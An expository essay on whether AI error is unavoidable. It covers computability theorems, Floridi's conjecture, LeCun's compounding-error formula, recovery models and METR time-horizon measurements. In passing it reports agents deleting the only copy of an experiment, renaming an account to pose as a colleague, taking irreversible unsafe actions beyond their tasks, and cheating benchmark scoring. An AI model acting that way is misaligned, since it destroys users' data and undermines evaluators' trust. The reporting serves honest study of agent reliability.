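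The argument depends heavily on how trust is defined. The proof that G terminates assumes that A is accurate. Without that assumption, a person can prove only that *if* A is accurate, then G terminates, and an AI system could prove that too. People who trust A can prove more because they have an extra assumption, not because they have an insight that machines lack. A second machine programmed to assume that A is accurate could also certify that G terminates.

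The assumption may also be poorly supported. Panigrahy and Sharan allow trust to be based on either tests or proof, so a solution that is "provably correct" in their sense can depend on an unproved assumption.

The same problem can arise for people, as with the sentence "Maria will never assert this sentence." It is false if Maria ever asserts it, but if she never does, it is true and everyone else can truthfully assert it. The fact that she can't do so hardly shows that she is less intelligent than they are.

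The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose used Gödel's theorem to argue for a much stronger conclusion, that people have mathematical insights no machine can have because they can see that Gödel's unprovable statements are true. A core objection is that people cannot be certain their own reasoning is sound. Panigrahy and Sharan distinguish their theorem from the Lucas-Penrose argument and do not claim that human reasoning is superior. They also describe their result as a worst case, since an accurate and trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

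The theorem's standard for human-level reasoning is extremely strict. A system must be able to solve every problem that any person can provably solve, which no individual person can do. Definitions of AGI based on the abilities of a well-educated adult require much less. The theorem does not rule out a system that abstains only on contrived programs like G and is general by any ordinary standard. A system that guessed on those programs instead would not be accurate in the strict sense, but few users would ever notice.

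A version of the theorem relaxes the requirement of accuracy. If A outputs "halts" with probability p, the program's real chance of halting must be within 0.25 of p. Even then, there is a program that provably halts with a probability of at least 0.99 but on which A always abstains. The relaxed requirement applies to each program separately, whereas calibration in Kalai and Vempala's theorem is an average over many statements. A system that is badly wrong about even one program in a billion does not meet the requirement, so the result does not apply to systems that are very reliable but occasionally make large errors.

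### Floridi's conjecture

Luciano Floridi, a philosopher at Yale, proposed a general law connecting error and breadth. Floridi (2025), in *A Conjecture on a Fundamental Trade-Off between Certainty and Scope*, writes it as

C(M) × S(M) ≤ k

C(M) is the certainty of a system M, which is 1 minus its highest probability of error on any input. S(M) is its scope, which is the Kolmogorov complexity of its set of possible inputs plus that of its set of possible outputs. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces something. The constant k lies between 0 and 1 and is the same for every "sufficiently expressive" AI system. If the conjecture is true, a system that is certain never to err has a scope of at most k, and any system with a wider scope has some error that no training or engineering can remove.

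Floridi's examples make the conjecture plausible. A calculator for single-digit sums can be perfect, while GPT-4 handles almost any text and makes mistakes. He also cites established results that suggest the same trade-off, such as the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no learning algorithm is best at every task, but he does not derive the conjecture from them. He describes it as open, and says that if forced to choose he would expect it to be an "empirical regularity" rather than a theorem.

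Immediato (2025), in *Epistemic Trade-Off*, called the intuition compelling but objected that no algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so engineers cannot apply the formula to a real system. Immediato (2025), in *No Universal Hyperbola*, then disproved the published inequality under both standard versions of Kolmogorov complexity.

In the "prefix-free" version, every object has a complexity of at least one bit, so S(M) is at least 2. Any system with a certainty of at least one half, including the calculator, then has a product of at least 1, which is more than k and so breaks the rule.

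A lookup table is enough to refute the "plain" version. One example is a program that finds the right number for each name in a telephone directory of a million random numbers. The program never errs, so its certainty is 1. Because the numbers are random, no short program can produce them, and the scope comes to millions of bits. The inequality would still fail with a larger k, since the directory could be larger too. Floridi could reply that a lookup table is not "sufficiently expressive", a phrase he does not define precisely. Immediato answers that excluding such finite systems would also exclude the cases that motivated the conjecture.

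The formula has other problems as a measure of breadth and error. A short program can print every possible text of up to a million characters, so the set of all such texts has a very low Kolmogorov complexity. By this measure, a language model that accepts any of them could have less scope than the telephone directory. Certainty depends only on the worst input, so a model that always gives the same answer to the same question has a certainty of 0 if it gets even one question in a trillion wrong, the same as a model that is always wrong.

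The informal idea that broader systems are harder to make reliable may still be true despite the disproof. Wei and colleagues' test with retrieved documents suggests that the difficulty depends partly on the information the systems have.

### What a demand for zero error would cost

The theorems on computability are much better established than Floridi's conjecture. They imply that a system can avoid all error only if it takes on a restricted set of questions or leaves some unanswered. This applies to every program, whether its behaviour comes from data or from rules. Critics who object to statistical models merely because they sometimes err are therefore setting a standard that no fully general system can meet. They can still argue that statistical models err more often or more dangerously than some alternative would.

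How much generality a system would have to give up to avoid error depends on the field. A system that asserted only statements whose proofs a computer had checked could still cover a great deal of mathematics. Medicine and contract law have no comparable check, and a system that answered only when certain would rarely answer there.

Gödel's and Turing's theorems don't explain the mistakes that current systems make. When an agent books a flight for the wrong day, the right answer was computable and usually easy to find. The theorems apply equally to an agent that gets half its bookings wrong and to one that gets one in a billion wrong.

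## Whether small errors add up to failure on long tasks

Even a system that goes wrong on only one step in a thousand will average ten errors on a long task of ten thousand steps. Premise 2 depends on this accumulation of errors, and LeCun's formula is the usual way to calculate its effect.

### LeCun's formula

Let e be the probability that a token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. The first token stays inside with probability 1 − e. If the second token has the same chance whatever the first one was, both stay inside with probability (1 − e) × (1 − e). For an answer of n tokens,

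P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

With e = 0.001, an answer of 1,000 tokens is correct about 37% of the time, and an answer of 10,000 tokens less than 0.01% of the time. To get 99% of its 10,000-token answers right, a model could make only about one such error per million tokens.

LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, slides for a Harvard lecture, put the formula under the words "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed". (Auto-regressive models generate text token by token.) He added, "It's not fixable (without a major redesign)." He had made the same argument in a 2023 thread, which the Japanese page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* reproduces. In the thread, he granted that training can make e smaller but said it cannot eliminate the problem.

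LeCun wants a redesigned system that plans before it acts. Its central part is a world model, which predicts how an imagined action would change the current state of the world. The system searches for the sequence of actions whose predicted result comes closest to its goal without breaking built-in safety limits. LeCun would train the world model on video and other sensory data. His proposed design, JEPA (joint embedding predictive architecture), predicts an abstract summary of what comes next and ignores unpredictable details. Brown University (2026) reported him still making this case, saying that a system that can predict the results of its actions can use those predictions to plan.

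A world model of this kind also learns from data, so premise 1 applies to it too. Its forecast for step ten depends on its forecast for step nine, so errors can build up. Such a system would recover from these errors by comparing its forecasts with what happens and planning again, but LeCun's formula has no term for recovery.

Even where the formula is exactly right, it sets no fixed limit on the length of task a model can do. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearranged it to find the number of steps H at which the chance of success falls to s, for a model that gets each step right with probability p:

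H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing a 69-step task. At 99.9% accuracy the task can be 693 steps long, and at 99.99% it can be 6,931. Each tenfold cut in the error rate makes the feasible task about ten times as long, so an improvement that barely shows on a short test can matter a great deal on a long one. LeCun is right that training cannot bring the error rate to zero, but real tasks have a finite length, so the rate only has to be low enough for that length.

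The same equation also supports the critics. A model with 99.9% accuracy per step has a 50% chance of finishing a 693-step task, but a user who wants a 99% chance of success can give it tasks of at most 10 steps.

### Errors in a few key tokens

*Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026), a short post on a Stanford website, lists three assumptions behind the formula: that the error rate is the same at every token, that errors are independent, and that the model never recovers from an error.

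The first assumption is plainly false. After "the United States of", almost any model will produce "America", while the figure in "the contract expires in 2031" is much easier to get wrong. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, proposed a formula with two error rates:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Here k is the number of key tokens, which depend on distant context or outside knowledge, and e_key is their error rate. The other n − k tokens have a much lower error rate, e_non, which Arbuzov and colleagues expect to approach zero as context accumulates. They cite one measurement where about 9% of the tokens in natural text depended substantially on distant context, and other work that puts the share of decisive tokens between 5% and 10%.

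Concentrating the errors in a few tokens does not in itself slow the decay. If a 1,000-token answer has 90 key tokens, each with a 1% chance of error, and no errors elsewhere, it is correct about 40% of the time. Spreading the same risk evenly over all 1,000 tokens gives about 41%. The rate of decay depends on how quickly k, the number of key tokens, grows as answers get longer. The table continues this example under four assumptions.

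| Growth of key tokens | Key tokens in 10,000 | Chance of a correct answer | Key tokens in 100,000 | Chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to length | 900 | 0.01% | 9,000 | practically 0 |
| With the square root of length | 285 | 6% | 900 | 0.01% |
| With the logarithm of length | 120 | 30% | 150 | 22% |
| No growth after the first 90 | 90 | 40% | 90 | 40% |

Arbuzov and colleagues favour the last three rows. They reason that even a book-length argument depends on a limited number of decisions, and they point to a system that compressed its context by 99% and lost less than 1.5% in accuracy. But if key tokens make up a steady 9% of real text, it belongs in the first row, where success decays exponentially, as LeCun said. They concede that nobody has measured k and the two error rates on the same benchmark, and that their decay curves are not fitted to data. Also,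 the model doesn't necessarily err on tokens that depend on distant context. The paper gives good reasons to doubt that e is uniform, but it doesn't establish how fast success falls.

### Whether errors are independent

LeCun has become more careful about the second assumption. He called it a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, according to *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025). His slides from September 2025 add the words "assuming independence of errors" to the formula, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

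Suppose an agent does 100 tasks of 100 steps each and gets 1% of the steps wrong, for a total of 100 errors. If the errors are independent, about 37 tasks will have no errors. If all the errors fall in ten unusually hard tasks, 90 will have none. At the same error rate per step, clustered errors therefore leave more tasks error-free than the formula for independent errors predicts.

Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) at Postman, a company that makes tools for APIs, compared the prediction with results in *APIFlow-Bench*. APIs are the interfaces through which programs send each other requests. The benchmark simulates business systems in which an agent must complete subtasks such as renewing expired credentials and repairing rejected requests. The researchers first measured how often each of 19 models passed each subtask alone, then tested chains of up to 20 subtasks. Multiplying the separate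 pass rates predicted that the models would pass 41.4% of the 20-subtask chains, but they passed 74.4%. GPT-5.5's mean pass rate of 94.9% per subtask implied that it would pass about 35% of these chains, but it passed 72.7%.

Part of this gap comes from the scoring. The grader checks a chain's final result and only those earlier steps that the result depends on, so an agent can skip some of the work. Successful runs on the 20-subtask chains used a median of 14 calls. The 74.4% also leaves out two of the eleven simulated systems, which contained many chains that no model passed. Including them lowers the figure to 60.9%.

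The failures were very unevenly spread. In 169 of the 219 failed runs on the remaining nine systems, the agent did the work correctly but reported the wrong final answer, and 167 of those runs came from two systems. This pattern looks much more like a few tasks with a particular trap than a small, constant risk at every step. Wan and colleagues suggest that a longer chain is riskier mainly because it gives an agent more chances to reach a step it can't do.

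### Errors that lead to more errors

Errors can also cluster because one causes the next. This doesn't affect LeCun's formula, which treats an answer as lost after its first error. But it matters a great deal if the agent might still recover, because each new mistake makes recovery harder.

Researchers had worried about accumulating errors long before AI agents. A language model learns from text written by people, but when it generates text it has to continue from its own output, including any mistakes. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) applied bounds from imitation learning, in which machines learn by copying an expert. If an error doesn't affect later steps, the expected number of errors grows in proportion to the length of the text, but in the worst case it grows with the square of the length. With a 0.1% chance of error at each token, a 1,000-token text would average one error if errors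 were independent, and about 368 if the first error spoiled every token after it.

In a 2023 online discussion, *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, one participant defended LeCun's side with a better argument than the formula. The participant's example was a chess game in which GPT-4 played legal, decent moves until about thirty moves in, then lost track of the pieces and suggested three illegal moves. The participant argued that a model handles its own errors well only where its training text shows people making similar errors and then continuing correctly. The internet is full of small grammatical errors followed by good grammar, so a model's grammar may never break down. Published papers rarely include the mistakes their authors made along the way, so a model would learn less from them about recovering from errors.

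The same participant also tried to prove that drift is inevitable. If a model's probabilities differ even slightly from those of human text, then the model's probability of producing a typical human text, relative to people's, shrinks exponentially as the text gets longer. Another participant replied that this is true of almost any two processes that differ. Two competent novelists, for example, would be extremely unlikely to write each other's books. The second participant argued that a model doesn't have to reproduce a particular text, as long as each next step makes sense. By the end of the exchange, the first participant had become less convinced that language models were doomed.

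Sinha and colleagues tested the effect of earlier errors directly. They gave models a list of common five-letter words, each assigned a whole number from −99 to 99. On each turn, a model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best of this group, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on, so assuming a constant error rate e would have overestimated the models' reliability.

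Sinha and colleagues then rewrote the record of the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, and measured its accuracy at turn 100. When the record contained no errors, models with more than 200 billion parameters stayed nearly perfect. The more errors it contained, the more new mistakes the models made, an effect they call self-conditioning. Making the models larger did not solve the problem. One plausible cause is that a language model tends to continue a text in the way it began, so wrong sums in the record make further wrong sums more likely.

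In tests by Sinha and colleagues, reasoning before answering removed the effect. Versions of Qwen3 trained to reason first stayed equally accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. The researchers offer two possible explanations: the models were trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards success at a task more than faithful continuation of a text, and they worked out each sum afresh without referring to their old answers. Instructing a model to recheck its previous answers helped much less, because the checks used up its limited context and contained arithmetic errors.

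Reasoning also let models add more numbers in a single turn. Large models that answered directly could not reliably add more than about six. With reasoning, Claude 4 Sonnet could add 432 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, and GPT-5 could add 2,176. By LeCun's formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to roughly one uncorrected error in 10,000 steps. These results are from 2025, and the task was far simpler than most paid work.

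It is less certain how much self-conditioning matters in practice. Sinha and colleagues read failed runs from three more realistic agent benchmarks and judged that 20% to 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning, depending on the benchmark. *Pigeonholing* (2026), whose tests included GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, reports that earlier mistakes in a conversation can lead a model to make errors even on problems where it was initially confident. So reasoning models may be less affected by their own errors, but one experiment with sums doesn't show that they are unaffected.

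### Recovery

The quickest reply to LeCun in the 2023 discussion concerned the third assumption. A model that reasons in writing can notice and correct a wrong intermediate answer, so the chance of a correct final answer can rise as the text gets longer. In *AI for the Real World*, Gamble quotes LeCun as calling this a "very, very inefficient way" to make these systems approach reasoning. That may be so, but the inefficiency doesn't prevent a model from correcting its errors.

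Formal versions of the argument often assume that a model cannot recover from its errors. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) analyses how the quality of long outputs decays. It measures the distance between the model's text and a reference text, and assumes that adding tokens never reduces this distance, so a later correction cannot help. That assumption is reasonable if every token has to match the reference, but not if the reader only wants the right answer at the end.

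LeCun could reply that his e means the chance of leaving the set of correct answers for good. If an answer that contains an error and its correction still counts as correct, then it never left the set, and the no-recovery assumption holds by definition. But e is then the rate of errors that the model never corrects, and nobody can infer that rate from how often the model makes errors.

Recovery is easy to add to the model. Suppose an agent is either on track or off track. At each step it goes off track with probability e, and if it is off track it gets back with probability r. In the long run it must leave the track as often as it returns, so if A is the share of time it spends on track, A × e = (1 − A) × r. Therefore

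A = r / (e + r)

With e = 0.01 and r = 0.2, the agent is on track 0.2/0.21, or about 95%, of the time. Over 1,000 steps it goes off track nine or ten times and takes five steps on average to get back. Its chance of being on track is 95% at both step 1,000 and step 100,000. LeCun's formula gives its chance of completing 1,000 steps without any error, which is only 0.004%. If r = 0, the agent never gets back on track, so the long-run share of time it spends on track is zero.

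Miranda proposes fitting this recovery model and LeCun's formula to the success rates of systems that work with a strict checker, such as a program that verifies mathematical proofs, but reports no results. According to Miranda, if the recovery model fitted better, the useful comparison would be between language models with and without a checker, and there would be less reason to abandon language models for another design.

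*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives figures that could stand in for e and r. The paper covers 2,518 agent runs, and in each one two people had separately located the first mistake. In the software and computer-use runs, every step was also labeled correct or incorrect. The third row below applies the formula for A to these figures.

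| | Software engineering | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Next step wrong after a correct step (e) | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Next step wrong after a wrong step (1 − r) | 40.4% | 58.1% |
| Long-run share of correct steps, r/(e + r) | 95% | 89% |
| Runs that solved the task despite a first mistake | 72% | 19% |

The last two rows differ because a correct step may not repair an earlier mistake. An agent that has edited the wrong file can make its next edits to that file correctly and still leave the mistake in place. In 84.1% of the failed runs in these two fields, the last step looked correct. The true r, the chance of undoing the damage, must be much lower than the step labels imply, at least for computer use. Errors also jump after a wrong step partly because some runs were harder than others, so the jump doesn't measure self-conditioning alone.

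Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference between the two fields to feedback. Software agents usually failed to notice their mistakes by themselves, but a failing test or an error message exposed them, and a passing test confirmed the repair. Computer-use agents more often noticed that something was wrong but had no comparable way to check whether they had fixed it. Recovery therefore depends on the environment as well as the model, and the same agent could have a high r in one job and a low r in another.

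Agents do worse in other measurements. *ReflectPO* (2026) followed a small model, Qwen3-8B, through tests of customer service and tool use. The model later recovered from about 19% of its wrong steps and corrected all its errors in about 14% of the runs that contained any. Larger models may well do better.

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to analyse 95 failed runs from systems in which several agents work together. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in most of those cases no agent acted on it. Agents sometimes changed their next action but kept the false belief behind it, and no response fully removed the fault. Because the study included only failed runs, it shows how recovery can fail but not how often agents recover.

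Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. Instead of looking Turner up in the directory, the agent renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. Under LeCun's formula, this counts as one fatal error. But the agent could have noticed its mistake on any of those 81 turns, and a more capable agent might have noticed it on the first.

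Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, surveyed 1,547 papers on long tasks and concluded that independent compounding is "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". It serves as a baseline to compare with observations, and real agents sometimes do better than it predicts and sometimes worse. In a simulated vending-machine business, for example, capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it fell into a loop of confusion and rarely got out. Nobody can yet reliably predict what sets off these breakdowns. Even if the average failure rate were low, a single bad run might ruin a business. Researchers have to fit data to learn how the failure rate changes with task length, because the compounding formula alone can't settle it.

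### Actions that cannot be undone

Whether recovery helps depends on how success is judged. A programmer can break a program ten times while writing it without doing any harm, as long as the released version works. The same is true of a draft report or a proof that someone checks before publication. If a task is judged only on its final state, the 95% in the two-state example is the chance of success. For a service that runs continuously, such as monitoring a patient, it means being wrong 5% of the time. If even one error counts as failure, recovery doesn't help and LeCun's formula applies in full.

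Many jobs include a few actions that can't be undone. An agent can rewrite a draft email, but it can't take back one that a customer has read. Suppose that one in twenty of the errors in the example is irreversible. The agent then has a 62% chance of getting through 1,000 steps without an irreversible error, and less than a 1% chance of getting through 10,000. The chance again decays exponentially, but at a rate of 0.05% per step instead of 1%. Premise 2 is therefore sound for errors that nobody undoes, but much too pessimistic if it counts every error.

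Rahman and colleagues found such errors even in runs that counted as successes on their benchmarks. One agent ran out of disk space while building a project and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long experiment. Their audit flagged 65 unsafe actions, none required by the task. Of these, 75% were irreversible, or roughly one irreversible action for every fifty runs. If such actions occurred independently at that rate, an agent would have about a 36% chance of completing fifty runs without one.

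Irreversible actions also limit the remedies for self-conditioning. Sinha and colleagues found that deleting older turns from the record made models more accurate, but their task involved nothing outside the conversation. An agent that has paid the wrong supplier still has to correct the payment after the record of it is deleted. The main finding of *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) is that deletion makes agents perform worse in such cases.

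LeCun's case for predicting the results of an action before taking it is strongest when the action can't be undone. An agent can discover a bad edit by running a test and then fix it, but if it deletes a directory and then learns that it held the only copy of an experiment, the experiment is already lost.

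## How often AI agents fail as tasks get longer

Most of the data on how agents' success changes with task length comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, though agents are often several times faster. It reports its results as time horizons. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

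### How METR measures a time horizon

METR measures the length of a task by timing people on it. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average. The length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that takes one person an hour and another four hours counts as √(1 × 4) = 2 hours long. Where METR has no reliable human time, it uses an estimate.

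An agent then attempts every task, usually six to eight times, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. METR's staff look for runs in which the agent cheated the scoring. Finally, METR fits a curve to each model's results. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives a formula equivalent to this one for the chance of success on a task of length t:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

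In this log-logistic curve, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With h = 8 hours and β = 1, a model has a 50% chance of completing an eight-hour task and an 80% chance of completing a two-hour task, so its 80% horizon is two hours.

An agent with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily work unattended for eight hours. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand separate one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could each solve one. By the same reasoning, a month of answering customers is a great many short tasks. An agent's record over that month would depend on how rarely it fails at short tasks, which a 50% horizon predicts poorly.

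### The figures for late 2026

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, reported 50% horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The best model of March 2025 had a horizon of about an hour. Horizons are now doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with every seven months in METR's original estimate for 2019 to 2025. On coding and optimization tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

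The models did worse on work that needs judgement and gives no quick feedback. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report by MIT Technology Review, describes two such tasks. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful. In the other, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues found improvement on hard-to-score tasks, but the 27-hour figure does not apply to those tasks.

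The trend in time horizons is better established than any single model's horizon. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) described an earlier suite of 228 tasks, 31 of which would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. Its confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5's horizon ran from under 3 hours to over 12. The estimate also depends on which tasks are included. Leaving out the publicly available ones cut Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to about 7.

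*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were less certain, since a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between individual testers would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

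Even with that uncertainty, the growth is hard to reconcile with a fixed limit on task length. An agent whose horizon grows from one hour to 27 must fail far less often per hour of work. However, the growth doesn't refute premise 2, because success still falls as tasks get longer, and how it falls is what matters.

### Ord's half-life

In *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord suggested the simplest pattern, in which an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that the task would take a human. This is a constant-hazard model, where the hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next moment given no failure so far. It is LeCun's formula with minutes in place of tokens. The success rate halves each time the task gets longer by the agent's 50% horizon, so that horizon is the agent's half-life. An agent with a half-life of one hour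 would complete 25% of two-hour tasks and 0.4% of eight-hour tasks.

The model also gives the horizon T for any other success rate p:

T(p) = T(50%) × ln(p) / ln(0.5)

On Ord's curve, the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about one seventieth. Each further nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by ten. METR had put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizons at 59 minutes for 50% success and 15 minutes for 80%. That ratio is a quarter rather than a third, but the difference was within the margin of error. Ord's curve fitted about as well as METR's, with one adjustable number instead of two. Ord took this as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them can fail the whole task, and that the agents of early 2025 were not very good at recovering from mistakes.

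Ord changed position in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord describes a reanalysis by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve. Engineers often use this curve for the lifetimes of machine parts. It adds a shape parameter, k:

P(success) = 0.5^((t / T(50%))^k)

The hazard is constant if k is 1, rises with time if k is above 1, as it does for a part that wears out, and falls if k is below 1. Hamilton's estimate of k was significantly below 1 for every model. Ord puts the typical value at about 0.6, while *On Economics of ASI Agents* gives Hamilton's range for leading models as roughly 0.6 to 0.9. For the people in METR's data, k was about 0.37. The table shows what these values mean for agents and people with the same 50% horizon.

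| Task length | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Agents (k = 0.6) | People (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the 50% horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| The 50% horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Ten times the 50% horizon | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

Agents do better than exponential decay would predict on very long tasks but worse on short ones, which is a problem for anyone who wants short tasks done almost perfectly.

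Ord's title suggests that an agent becomes less likely to fail the further it gets into a task. METR's data can't show this directly, because METR records only whether each attempt passed, and the curves compare short tasks with long ones. A mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same pattern. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 2% risk of failure per hour and the other half a 60% risk. An agent would complete 69% of one-hour tasks. If every task carried the same 31% risk per hour, it would complete about 2% of ten-hour tasks. With the mixture, it would complete 41%, nearly all of them from the easier half. The hazard appears to fall even though the risk within each task stays constant. Ord had made the same point in 2025 about the human curve, which combines people of different ability.

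### Failures that repeat

Repeated runs give some support to the mixture explanation. METR looked at how GPT-5 did on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. At the time, METR estimated the model's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on about a third, and varied from run to run on the rest.

GPT-5 attempted each task six times and got the same result every time on about two thirds of the tasks. If each attempt had been a coin toss, that would have happened on only about 3% of them. Much of its failure was therefore systematic, caused by something about the task that it could not handle rather than by chance.

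This difference affects how much retrying helps. If each attempt were a coin toss, a second attempt would raise the share of tasks solved at least once from 50% to 75%, and ten attempts would raise it to 99.9%. With GPT-5's pattern, assuming even odds on the tasks where its results varied, two attempts would solve 58% and ten would solve 67%. But a user who could tell in advance which tasks GPT-5 consistently solves could delegate those with some confidence.

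Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also found that the risk of failure doesn't always build steadily as tasks get longer. The study used a flexible curve to convert the time humans need for a task into its difficulty for AI, with data from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty barely rose between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. If each minute of human time carried the same risk of failure, an agent that completed 95% of two-minute tasks would complete only 46% of 30-minute ones.

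Outside that range, difficulty rose roughly with the logarithm of the time humans needed. Extending a time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth in time horizons may have been easier than it looked on METR's chart. Recent models are well past the range where difficulty barely rose.

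This evidence fits the explanation Wan and colleagues gave for their chains of API calls, which is that a longer task is riskier mainly because it gives the agent more chances to meet something it can't do. Premise 2 is right that longer tasks fail more often, but a small, constant chance of error at each step explains this poorly.

### How short a task must be for 99% success

Few employers would accept work that fails half the time, but METR does not report 99% horizons. Measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Estimating a 99% horizon therefore requires extending a fitted curve beyond the range where the data are good. The next table illustrates this for an agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours.

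| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 8.7 hours | 23 minutes |
| Weibull, k = 0.9 | 7.7 hours | 15 minutes |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 4.1 hours | 1.4 minutes |
| Log-logistic, as steep as for Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.8 hours | 16 minutes |
| Log-logistic, as steep as for Claude Opus 4.6 | about 2.5 hours | under a minute |

Ord reports that the log-logistic curve gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long as the Weibull curve. That factor would turn the 1.4 minutes in the table into about 28 minutes. But it does not hold for every model, because the log-logistic result depends heavily on β, as the last two rows show.

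It is unclear from the data which curve is right. METR compared several by fitting each to the data with one family of similar tasks left out, then testing how well it predicted the results on that family. A log-logistic curve with the same β for every model did best, but the Weibull curve and most other log-logistic versions were close behind. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull on general grounds and concludes that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain.

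A model's few failures on very easy tasks have a surprisingly large effect on its estimated time horizons. METR took Opus 4.6's results and changed every failure on a task under 15 minutes to a success. Although the altered results were strictly better, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the fitted curve could now drop more steeply. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to just over two hours. A forecaster might reasonably treat those easy failures as noise. But if the tasks were sound, they may be the most important results in the set for someone deciding whether to leave an agent unsupervised, because an agent that fails even 2% of trivial tasks has no 99% horizon.

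METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% horizons have. If horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months and the curve kept its shape, the 99% horizon would reach 27 hours about 22 months after the 50% horizon did, assuming a constant hazard. With k = 0.6, the delay would be about three years. Either delay would matter a lot to a business planning for next year, but neither supports the claim that such reliability is out of reach. The trend might slow before then, which would lengthen both delays.

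### Comparing agents with people on the same tasks

People fail METR's tasks too. In the 2025 data, their success rate fell to about 50% on tasks of an hour and a half, but it was still above 20% on tasks of 12 hours. If the risk of failure per minute were constant, it would have been about 0.4% at 12 hours, which is eight half-lives. Ord's essay gives 6.25%, which understates the contrast. Ord thought the slower decline might mean that people are better at correcting failed subtasks, and that if so, current AI has a notable inefficiency.

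Several features of the test make that comparison doubtful. A review of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR's original paper, points out that people and models worked under different conditions. People had an eight-hour limit, for example, and only their successful attempts counted towards a task's length. If one person finishes a task in two hours and four others give up, it counts as a two-hour task. ErnestScribbler found that including failed human attempts raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%, because the tasks the models had completed turned out to be longer than METR's figures implied. If METR also gave its hardest tasks to its strongest testers, even the doubling time could be wrong, but only METR has the data to test that.

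The human curve also gives absurd results when extended. With k = 0.37 and a 50% horizon of an hour and a half, people would reach 99% success only on tasks lasting less than a tenth of a second. Nobody is that unreliable, so the curve must partly reflect the mixture of testers and tasks. The 99% figures for agents are doubtful for the same reason, since they come from the same kind of extrapolation.

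METR's testers were also new to the projects they worked on. METR compares them to new hires or freelance contractors and says that professionals who know a project would probably be faster. The testers' 50% success rate on 90-minute tasks therefore doesn't measure how often professionals fail at their own jobs. It is fair to say that models now match capable newcomers on self-contained software tasks, but this is little evidence that they match experienced employees.

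### Four kinds of reliability

Time horizons reflect both how hard a task an agent can manage and how dependably it manages it. Rabanser and colleagues tried to separate the two using 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench and 165 research tasks from GAIA. They borrowed four dimensions of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries.

| Dimension | Test | Result |
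|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Five runs of each task under the same conditions | Low for all models, which tended to choose similar actions but in a different order |
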